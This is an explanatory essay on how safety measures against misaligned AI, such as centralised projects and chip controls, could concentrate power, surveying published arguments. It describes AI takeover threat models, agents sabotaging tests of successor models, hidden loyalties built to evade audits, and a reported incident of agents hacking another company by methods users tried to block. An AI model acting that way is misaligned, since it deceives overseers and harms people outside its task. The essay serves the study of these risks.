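# How measures against misaligned AI can concentrate power

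## The two risks and the measures that link them

Advanced AI could take away most people's say over the future in two ways. AI systems might escape human control and pursue their own aims, or a few people might gain power over everyone else by using AI systems that work exactly as intended. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several measures to keep AI under control, including merging development into a single project and restricting who may own large numbers of AI chips. These measures also determine who controls AI, so a measure that makes AI less likely to escape human control can make it easier for a small group to dominate everyone else.

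Both dangers are now part of public debate. In October 2026 the Greek news site InfoCom reported, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), on a study by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They asked governments to oversee the automation of AI research. They listed a permanent loss of human control and a concentration of power as separate risks, and warned that a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state.

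### Misalignment and AI takeover

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines an AI system as aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Under this definition of alignment, the intended goals need not be good, so a system that faithfully helps a tyrant counts as aligned.

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain control of humanity's future against human wishes. The usual argument for expecting one starts from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help with almost any goal. A capable system with an unintended goal would then have a reason to gather power and to stop people from switching it off. If it were also more capable than humanity as a whole, it could succeed. The philosopher Sharadin objects that extreme power does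 not necessarily serve most goals better than moderate power, especially given the drawbacks of seizing it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a vastly superior system, and that open-ended goals such as maximising pleasure would always benefit from more resources. They consider the argument credible but not proven.

A nearer concern is that frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability, are handing a growing share of their research to AI agents. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) forecasts a possible "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents help to build the next model and sabotage the tests that would expose its faults,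 so that each misaligned successor is more capable than the last.

### Power concentration

Power concentration here means that a small group gains large and unchecked power over everyone else through control of AI. The group may be in a company or a state (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, covers the extreme case, where a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. It describes three ways this could happen, which can reinforce one another: a group could use AI to seize an institution, grow so rich that institutions no longer constrain it, or weaken other people's ability to see what is happening and organise against it.

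An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize control of a state illegitimately, belongs to the first of these. It would not complete the process by itself, because no single government makes all the important decisions today.

Researchers can already measure some concentration. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. However, a large market share does not amount to unchecked power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Nor does the paper treat wide diffusion as automatically safe, since it raises the question of whether anyone can monitor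 powerful capabilities once many people hold them.

In an AI takeover the AI disobeys people, whereas in a concentration of power it obeys too few of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that progress on alignment, which makes a takeover less likely, also gives a would-be dictator a usable tool. Nobody can use an AI system to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably carries out its operator's plans. They think the size of this tradeoff depends on the technique and the circumstances, and that some kinds of alignment might avoid it.

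A government can use AI to strengthen its own control at the expense of its citizens, but according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, several parties can also lose control at once. Control is therefore not simply a fixed quantity that passes between people and machines. The two fears also have a common root. The forum essay *AI centralization and the one ring* observes that we would not be happy to hand total power to any AI system we know how to build, or to a human. In its account, society works partly because many people of roughly similar power depend on and restrain one another, and giving total power to either an AI or a human would remove that restraint.

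### Three risk factors for an AI-enabled coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a coup of this kind could happen. The report comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and identifies three developments that would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

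An AI workforce loyal only to a leader could concentrate power. An army needs soldiers and a ministry needs officials, and any of them can refuse an order. If AI systems did their work, a leader would not need their consent, and strikes or civil disobedience would lose much of their force. This could happen without an obvious plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military buys robots in a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order.

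Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve its institution while it advances someone else's interests. The main concern is executives at AI companies. A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could instruct them to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would build it into the one after, and so on until a model with that loyalty reached the armed forces. This closely resembles the misalignment cycle, except that a person chose the goal. There is a little experimental evidence that such loyalties are hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) built them into small models and found that auditors who did not know whom a model served could hardly tell it from an ordinary one.

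The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had comparable AI, rival groups could check one another. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow both among developers and inside each one. The number of frontier developers may shrink because training costs are rising, because the first company to automate its research may pull far ahead, or because a government merges the developers. Inside a developer, access may shrink because a company that replaces its researchers with AI no longer needs to let many people use its best models. Safety rules also keep dangerous capabilities from ordinary staff, but a chief executive or a head of state may be able to demand an exemption.

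Exclusive access makes the other two problems worse. A leader with a large advantage in AI could hide loyalties that nobody else has the tools to find, or get expert advice on placing obedient systems in the army. It is also the only one of the three that does not require governments and militaries to have already deployed AI widely.

Davidson and his co-authors think a coup is possible without aligned AI. A leader might unwittingly rely on systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the coup might succeed until those systems took power themselves. This qualifies Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument more than it contradicts it, since even a deceptive system has to obey for long enough to be useful, and visible misalignment would deter most plotters.

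All three factors assume AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. The report supports them mainly with scenarios and historical comparison, and proposes remedies including rules for AI behaviour, audits and shared access. The probability of such a coup remains a matter of judgement.

### Four measures for keeping AI under control

A centralised project is a single national or international organisation that takes over the development of the most capable AI from several competing developers. With no competitor close behind, it would have less reason to cut corners on safety.

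Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain dangerous AI capabilities. Having fewer developers would reduce the chance that a careless one builds a misaligned AI it cannot control.

Compute controls are rules on who may buy, own or use large quantities of AI chips, and for what. Training the most capable models takes many chips, so a government that knew where the chips were could find and stop a training run that seemed likely to produce an uncontrollable system.

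Limits on open weights apply to models whose developers publish the trained parameters, which lets anyone with enough hardware run and alter the models. If such a model turns out to be misaligned, its developer cannot recall it, though the developer could still correct or shut down a model kept on its own machines.

These categories overlap. Chip rules and limits on open weights are often used for nonproliferation, but they give power to different actors, which is a reason to examine them separately.

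Concern about misalignment supports the centralised project more directly than it supports the other measures. Forethought grants that a merger could ease the race between developers, pay for more safety research and improve information security, which protects model weights and research secrets from theft and tampering. Better security would also make it harder for an AI system to copy its own weights to outside computers. But governments may want a merger mainly to keep AI from terrorists and rival states, and some advocates have other reasons. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to the concentration of power that comes from leaving such a dangerous technology "in the hands of oligarchs". Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing calls for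 central management in the name of safety as a habit that returns with every major technology.

The other three measures come largely from work on misuse by malicious people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes tracking high-end chips and guarding model weights to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes limits on open weights in its chapter on malicious use, next to export controls and identity checks on customers. Developers would have to show that the risk of catastrophic harm is minimal before they release a model openly.

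A terrorist who steals a model is dangerous because the model does what the terrorist wants, which is a failure of access, not alignment. Nonproliferation also leaves in place the frontier developers, who train the systems most likely to escape control. Misalignment is therefore a weaker reason for the three measures, but it is still a reason, partly because some people might set an uncontrolled AI loose on purpose. The 2023 overview describes ChaosGPT, an agent that an open-source project built on GPT-4 and instructed to "destroy humanity". It lacked the ability to plan or to hack computers, and it failed. The overview also warns that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. This applies to reckless developers as well as malicious ones.

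### Four routes to concentrated power

A measure can concentrate power without anyone intending it. The forum post *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* calls efforts "structurally power-seeking" if they tend to increase the power of those who make them, and adds that this does not imply selfish motives or a misguided strategy. Measures can concentrate power in four main ways.

A measure against misaligned AI can concentrate power by removing rivals. Suppose a government merges three frontier developers into one. Before the merger, the army could use one company's AI to watch over another's, and if one company's systems had a hidden loyalty, the others would resist. Afterwards, no outside body has comparable tools, and every system the state uses could have the same flaw. Companies can also weaken rivalry without merging. Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point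 It at Cancer* (2026) mentions an industry request for an exemption from antitrust law on safety grounds and calls it dubious.

Measures against misaligned AI can concentrate power by narrowing access to it. For example, a developer might find that its newest model can break into well-defended networks. It might withhold the model from the public, then from most of its staff, until only the chief executive and a few officials can use it freely. Each step makes theft or misuse by outsiders less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues favoured restricted access, but they warned in their 2023 overview that governments that respond to terrorism by keeping AI with "a trusted minority" could overcorrect and open the way to an entrenched totalitarian regime.

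Measures against misaligned AI can tie developers to the state. After OpenAI agents hacked outside companies on their own in July 2026, leading developers reached an accord with the White House. According to a Townhall opinion piece, they agreed to embed third-party evaluators in their laboratories. The evaluators are there to check safety, and they might well catch an executive who was abusing the company's systems. But the piece also proposes that each developer commit to using at least 75% of its computing power to serve customers and researchers, and that the evaluators verify this. Nobody has adopted the proposal, but it illustrates how an arrangement made for safety checks can later be used to impose other demands on developers. 80,000 Hours makes the general point that more government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

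Finally, a measure can create an enforcer with exceptional powers. A limit on AI development has little effect unless someone can detect and stop violations. In their 2025 strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, through anything from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. An intelligence service with standing permission to cripple a foreign training run would be such an enforcer. The strategy is meant to prevent any one state from gaining a monopoly, and several states would hold the power to sabotage, so it may spread power out between countries. Within each country, though, very few people would probably decide whether to use that power.

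One measure can concentrate power by several of these routes at once. A centralised project run by a government removes rivals, narrows access and binds developers to the state, while a modest limit on open weights may do little more than keep certain models with the companies that made them. The size of the effect also depends on who holds the new powers and who can take them away. It has to be weighed against whatever the measure does to prevent an AI takeover. 80,000 Hours, which ranks both risks among the world's most pressing problems, finds it unclear whether concentrated power would on balance reduce or increase the other dangers of AI. It is still unsettled whether these side effects are large enough to change what governments and developers should do.

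## The case for accepting more concentrated control

Most people who accept more concentrated control over AI do so because they think some dangers will go unchecked unless someone is strong enough to stop everyone else. They consider that concentration of power worth accepting to prevent those dangers. They point to races between rivals, the prospect of cheap and devastating weapons, and the difficulty of protecting powerful AI from spies. Several of the writers whose arguments they use do not endorse the whole conclusion.

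### Why restraint has to be shared

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI. People who fear an AI takeover want researchers to have time to make each generation of systems safe before anyone builds the next. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simple example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) to show why one actor's restraint may not be enough.

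Two countries can each try to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leaders of Country A see the outcomes like this:

| What happens | Risk of human extinction | World order if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Country A builds it first | 50% | Country A dominates |
| Country B builds it first | 60% | Country B dominates |
| Neither country rushes | 10% | Somewhere between the two |

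In Carlsmith's example, Country A has good reason to rush if Country B is going to. Getting there first lowers the risk of extinction from 60% to 50%, and Country A prefers its own world order to its rival's. But if Country B holds back, Country A raises the risk from 10% to 50% by rushing, and a more favourable world order may not be worth that. The example therefore need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by rushing whatever the other did, so both would rush, although both would prefer that neither did.

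The example is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunters go for the stag only if they trust the others to do the same. Similarly, two countries will go slowly if each expects the other to, but will race if they expect a race. A government that insists its rival is bound to cheat may therefore bring about the race it fears. Even when the rival rushes, holding back could be the better choice if a second hurried project would add more extinction risk than its benefits justify.

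Whether a country does better by rushing or waiting depends on how it views its rival. Suppose Country A values extinction at 0 and its preferred world order at 100, and the compromise order lies halfway between the two countries' preferences. If Country A rushes while its rival waits, its expected value is 50. If both wait, its expected value is 90% of the compromise value, which exceeds 50 only if Country A values life under its rival at more than about 11. Leaders who consider a rival's victory almost as bad as extinction will therefore rush even against a patient rival. If both sides think this way, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

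A single developer can practise restraint without controlling anyone else. It can "burn a lead", which means spending its head start on safety work while staying in front, or it can drop out of the race. If a company is six months ahead of its nearest competitor, it can spend those months testing its newest model without inspecting anyone's data centre or forbidding anyone's training run. This hardly concentrates power, though the earlier race to win the lead may have done so. But the company gains only six months. A company that drops out can still publish safety research, but its competitors go on creating the danger it wanted to avoid.

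Shared restraint could last longer, but someone has to check that everyone complies. Within one country, this would not require the state to take over AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them, and an AI regulator could similarly review each company's safety evidence and protect its trade secrets while the companies kept competing.

Carlsmith thinks this arrangement would be much harder to maintain between hostile countries. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new model. The reviewers need to know how the model works, and American officials expect any Chinese reviewers to pass this information home, where a hidden project could use it. The two countries could solve the problem by sharing all their secrets, which would bring them close to running a single project. Or one country could become strong enough to impose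 limits on the other. Either way, fewer people end up controlling the most capable AI.

Enforcement would also have to extend from chips to algorithm research. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a hidden project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithm research does not require conspicuous buildings, so an authority that wanted to be sure nobody was doing it would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary". He thinks chip controls alone could hold for at least a few years, and that those years would be the most valuable for safety research.

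Carlsmith favours serious work on restraint, but his main worry is that it could concentrate power. He worries most about plans in which one country or coalition enforces the limits through AI-powered military dominance. He also thinks restraint could reduce the risk of concentration, because a slower pace would give societies time to adapt their checks and balances to AI.

The stag hunt itself weakens the case for a dominant enforcer. If each country wants to hold back as long as the other does, they mainly need reassurance and inspections, not someone who can coerce them both. Coercion matters more when a government doesn't believe that misaligned AI is dangerous, or wants to win so badly that it will rush regardless. Carlsmith accepts that such governments may exist. How much concentrated power shared restraint requires therefore depends on what rival leaders believe, which we can't determine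 from Carlsmith's percentages because he chose them for illustration.

### Policing offence-dominant weapons

Even if the great powers avoided a race, they might still have to keep the strongest AI from everyone else. The argument is that some technology is offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with it is much easier than defending against it. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples in their 2025 strategy. An engineered virus multiplies while scientists are still looking for a treatment. A power grid may run old software that its operators cannot update without interrupting the supply, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they have missed.

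In an online discussion of the 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration, one participant used this idea to argue for a monopoly or near-monopoly over the most powerful AI. Suppose an AI system can design a pathogen that a small group could make cheaply and that would kill hundreds of millions of people. Since nobody can recall published weights, society has to decide before the system spreads who may hold it. Restricting access becomes harder as training costs fall and more groups can afford to build a similar system.

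Someone therefore has to find unapproved training runs and stop them, even when the people behind them hide or fight back. If those people had AI as strong as the enforcer's, they could threaten to retaliate or demand concessions, so the enforcer would need stronger AI and would have to keep it from them. The enforcer could extend its surveillance each time training became cheaper, or use an early lead to carry out a "pivotal act", a single step that stopped anyone else from building a dangerous system.

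Critics of this argument would rather strengthen society's defences. Vaccines and better software would defeat many attacks, but defenders of enforcement reply that society would need protection against every cheap weapon a superintelligent system could design. One example is "mirror life", organisms built from reversed molecules that the immune system might fail to recognise. Scientists might find a defence against mirror bacteria and still have none against insect-sized drones. Defenders of enforcement also favour stronger defences, which would allow society to release more capable models safely. But installing them everywhere would take time, and until then only a few actors could safely hold the most powerful systems.

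Bargaining might also keep the peace, as nuclear deterrence has done between the great powers, but supporters of more concentrated control reply that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because so few governments have them. If thousands of groups could build comparable weapons, some owners would be terrorists or misaligned AI systems that wanted to use them. Even cautious owners could misjudge one another or fail to reach an agreement, and with so many owners, one would eventually attack.

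Governments could instead control the ingredients of the weapons, as they already do with fissile material and gene samples. This becomes less effective as weapons become cheaper. A nuclear bomb costs billions and destroys one city, whereas an engineered pathogen might cost far less and kill far more people. Preventing mirror life this way might require inspectors to monitor every relevant order and every biological laboratory on Earth, including hidden ones. An authority capable of that would have at least as much power as one that restricted access to AI.

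More than one country could act as the enforcer. The participant expects the United States and China each to keep a superintelligence under its own control and to block other countries from building one. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way during the Cold War to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while keeping their own. On this view, governments should divide political control of a few AI systems instead of giving many groups a powerful system each. For example, a legislature might vote on a system's priorities, and a long chain of officials might have to approve its most dangerous uses.

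The main objection is that the argument gives a reason for an enforcer to have superior power, but no reason to expect that it would use that power only against dangerous projects. An agency that can stop any unapproved training run can also stop one that would help an opposition party or a peaceful neighbouring country. Its job would include keeping other groups from becoming strong enough to restrain it. Its powers would also have to grow as training became cheaper, so it could not easily give them up after the first emergency had passed.

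The participant concedes part of this, agreeing that the danger of a coup would be greatest early on, when a few leaders were running the project, and that the legislature would need more insight and control at that stage. Those powers would make the proposal safer, but the legislature would have to secure them before the leaders were strong enough to ignore it. Whether rule by a small group would still be better than an AI takeover is a separate question.

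The premise about weapons is also uncertain. One cheap weapon with no affordable defence would be enough for the argument to hold, but its supporters are predicting what future AI could design. The balance between attack and defence also varies. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be fairly resilient. Another participant in the online debate suggested that if many groups had AI of similar strength, they might be able to build protected areas and not need a monopoly. This would probably fail if one group were far ahead, and nobody yet knows which situation to expect.

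### Nonproliferation without a monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the argument about weapons, but they do not want one state to dominate the others. They propose different rules for terrorists and for great powers.

Their nonproliferation policy is aimed at rogue actors, whom threats of retaliation may not deter. Governments would track high-end AI chips by licensing their sale and checking that they stayed at their declared locations. Developers would verify the identity of customers who wanted access to dangerous capabilities. They think societies should share technology widely when it favours defence, and restrict technology that favours attack when the harm could be catastrophic. When the harm would be local, they consider restriction debatable.

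Hendrycks and colleagues call deterrence through sabotage among the great powers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that seeks dominance through AI endangers its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the system, so they have a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing pressures that states already face, not calling for attacks. To prevent a wider war, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. Inspections would help states avoid sabotaging ordinary AI services.

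The strategy supports only part of the case for concentrated control, because it would let responsible states keep catastrophic capabilities from rogue actors but would not let any one state gain a monopoly. It compares low, medium and high levels of control and recommends the medium level, at which several states would have powerful AI and each would regulate its own developers lightly, for instance through mandatory safety tests. The high level includes nationalisation and a government project seeking global dominance. The strategy also suggests giving every citizen a personal key to a share of computing power, which the citizen could use or lease out, so that people would keep some economic leverage even if AI took over most work.

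Carlsmith suspects that mutual sabotage would be dangerously unstable, partly because it depends on countries being unable to defend their AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such defences impractical. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still damage it. That argument applies to huge facilities, and if advanced AI came to need far fewer chips, governments might struggle to find the projects they were supposed to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give way to slow development of superintelligence under the supervision of several countries.

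### The case for a government project

Others think that national governments must do more than regulate and deter. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued this in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people.

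The risk of theft is central to his argument. If Chinese intelligence made stealing a model's weights its top priority, he thinks a private company probably could not protect them. The company would need American intelligence agencies to vet its researchers and monitor them constantly, and the state would have to guard the data centres. Without that protection, one developer's caution would achieve little, because if it delayed a model over worrying safety tests, China or North Korea could still run a stolen copy with fewer precautions.

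Aschenbrenner also presents the government project as protection against concentrated power. A chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need employees' cooperation once AI had replaced most of them. He trusts courts, constitutions and military officers who refuse illegal orders more than he trusts a company's board, because those institutions have restrained governments for centuries. He points out that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to counterbalance the government's.

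He also argues that competing companies might race through the most dangerous period, and he doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if the situation changed every week. The government might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results, just as spies reported that China was catching up. It would also have to lead and, if necessary, enforce a nonproliferation regime.

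The developers might agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge and then work with the government as defence contractors such as Boeing do, so the project would not require outright nationalisation. Congress would provide money and oversight, allied democracies would take part, and private companies would later develop civilian uses. Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a prediction, but he also says he sees no other way. He is not confident that a government project would be competent.

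His technical forecasts have so far done better than his political ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, compared the essay with events up to 21 May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or were on course. But the developers had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The government had loosened export controls, and it had not set up the project using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it powers over private industry. The later White House accord on outside evaluators brought the state closer to the developers without merging them.

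Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines have not yet passed, so the government project may still appear. Its absence so far also does not show that companies can protect their models on their own. Kannegieter (2024) argued early on, in *AI Timelines and National Security*, that the timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner also has a financial interest in the subject, as the founder of an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024).

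Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the security argument. They consider it implausible that a developer could make itself secure against a rival superpower, and they think trying would do harm. They say Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many would take their skills abroad if the government removed them. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security against terrorist groups and disloyal insiders. The state could help by sharing intelligence about threats and allowing stricter background checks, without having to take over development. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is largely about which thieves matter most. Security against terrorists would be enough to stop a terrorist attack, but it would not stop a rival state from stealing a model and recklessly developing it further.

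A government project could also provoke the countries it was meant to outpace. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to notice a large American facility on satellite images and sabotage it before it can deliver dominance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States if its AI development seemed threatening enough, even if AI could never deliver dominance. They suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A secret military project would make that harder to show. Aschenbrenner hopes to reassure other countries by promising not to attack them and by sharing the peaceful benefits of AI, but they would have to trust a country that was about to become much stronger than them.

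Aschenbrenner's trust in existing institutions rests partly on officers who refuse illegal orders, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that AI systems could replace the people whose refusal now restrains a leader. Courts and legislatures would remain, but they also need someone to carry out their decisions. Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had worked out what a sound chain of command would look like. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, have since examined the chain of command and the ownership of such a project. The project's designers would have to decide whose orders the AI systems should refuse, and who could change that rule, before those systems took over the work of soldiers and officials.

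## The case that safety controls are the greater danger

Some critics think the controls meant to keep AI safe are more dangerous than AI itself. They argue that licences and restricted access would leave the technology with a few companies and officials, who might abuse it, lose it to thieves or make mistakes that nobody else could correct. These critics disagree about how seriously to take the risk of misalignment. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as speculative. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger seriously enough to consider a way of switching off most of the world's AI computing power. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that licensing would backfire even if AI became powerful enough to threaten humanity. Richard Ngo worries about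 AI displacing humanity, but he thinks people who want to prevent this provoke resistance by trying to gain power.

### Restricted access and the full model

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments could license their developers. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee such a model will never do harm, because it is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the model itself and let people use it only through a narrow service, such as a chatbot that refuses certain requests.

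Insiders at the company that runs the service still have the full model. They can retrain it for any purpose, study how it works inside and use it to build a better one. Howard thinks that if AI becomes extremely powerful, this difference in access could make a few groups stronger than any state, and that such large imbalances of power have historically led to violence and subjugation. Licensing would then create the kind of unaccountable power it was supposed to prevent.

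The rules also wouldn't keep the full model away from dangerous people. A criminal group could bribe or blackmail an employee to copy it. A government or large company could train its own, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million in 2023. Ambitious people could seek jobs wherever the full models were. The law-abiding public would have only the restricted version. The board that issued the licences would decide who could build the strongest models, which might make it the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for industry lobbying.

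Howard argues that if AI stops improving before it can threaten society, licensing does limited harm, mainly by protecting established companies. If AI keeps improving, he argues, licensing produces the extreme imbalance of power, so the policy does the most damage in the situation its supporters designed it for. He would rather regulate the uses of AI, make people liable for the harm they cause with it, and require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He also argues that if developers published their models, outside experts in computer security and biology could use the same tools as attackers to look for threats.

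This is a stronger argument against restricted access than against licensing in particular. Companies already keep their best models to themselves without any law requiring it, and Howard himself points out that Google's data, chips and customers give it advantages that reinforce one another. A licence makes the imbalance worse if it keeps challengers out, which depends on its design. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress proposed in 2026, would apply its full licensing scheme only to developers with very large revenues and AI spending, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026). This would burden established companies more than their challengers, although opponents worry that a regulator could change the threshold later.

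Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until someone connects it to something. This became harder to defend in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Howard could call this a use of the model, but then rules about use would have to cover what developers do inside their own laboratories, which is close to the regulation he opposes.

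### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor share many of Howard's objections but expect a less dramatic future. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will remain in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could resolve this. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. More observation would not settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to catch misaligned systems early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its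 owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it important decisions to make.

The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for this expectation. Mowshowitz, in *AI #178* (2026), considers it a sign of severe misalignment, because OpenAI's models completed tasks by methods that their users had tried to block. He says OpenAI presented it largely as a problem of weak containment and supervision. The faults did appear before anyone put the agents in charge of something important, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but by then the agents had harmed another company. The incident was not a catastrophe and does not show that one is likely, but it makes it harder to assume that a system will stay harmless until its owner decides to trust it.

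Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to oppose nonproliferation. If a few companies supply the models behind thousands of products, one flaw exposes them all at once, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping models secret has few other defenses when somebody steals one or finds a cheaper way to train one. And only researchers inside those few companies can examine the strongest models closely enough to study their safety.

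Critics of central control also argue that it can make AI systems more powerful. A model cannot tell from a single request whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud. A developer who wants it to refuse fraudsters may therefore give it access to more of the user's private data, such as search history, and leave more decisions to it. The safety measure gives the AI the kind of access and autonomy that people who fear a takeover want to avoid.

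They propose resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it, and laboratories' suppliers can screen orders for dangerous materials. Most of their proposals, including early warning systems and whistleblower protection, would help whether or not AI becomes superintelligent. They treat open models and stronger competition separately, because these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They call this tension "inescapable" and advise governments to promote openness cautiously while preparing to change course.

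That advice is hard to reconcile with another of their principles, that governments should prefer policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They say open models could do great harm if superintelligence is possible, and a government that changed its mind could not recall published weights. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Howard compares them to leaded petrol, which stayed in use for decades because some companies profited from it.

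Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because other developers soon catch up. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but AI has no equally scarce ingredient. To keep the restrictions working, officials would have to license models, then restrict open weights, then perhaps decide where researchers could work. The American government once tried similar restrictions on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

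Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet briefly gave attackers the advantage, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. AI could let attackers do the same to hospitals, schools and power grids, and restricting the strongest models might help in the short run. Resilience also requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit the American government handles these badly. A delay of a few months could be valuable if hospitals used it to repair their software, but otherwise the restriction would concentrate access to the models with very little benefit.

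### Defensive acceleration

Buterin wants people to build such defences quickly, and in a form that no central authority has to run. He introduced the idea in the essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and developed it further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up protective technologies more than ones that help attackers, while avoiding those that give more power to a central authority.

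His main example is a future pandemic. Wastewater tests detect the virus early, pocket devices warn people when it is in the air, and published instructions let any modern hospital make a vaccine. About 60% of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Because most buildings already filter their air, this is enough to end the outbreak.

Buterin criticises people who want to decentralise AI without improving defence. If attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who takes charge permanently. He also thinks decentralisation alone does not address the risk that AI systems will disempower humanity as a whole. But he distrusts centralised defence, because the authority in charge may cause the disaster or misunderstand it. He notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid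 spreads through the air.

The objection he found most compelling was that there might be too little time. If superintelligence is a few years away, better defences will not be enough, and someone also has to slow down the dangerous work. His first answer was legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or data centre would then have a strong financial reason to secure its computers.

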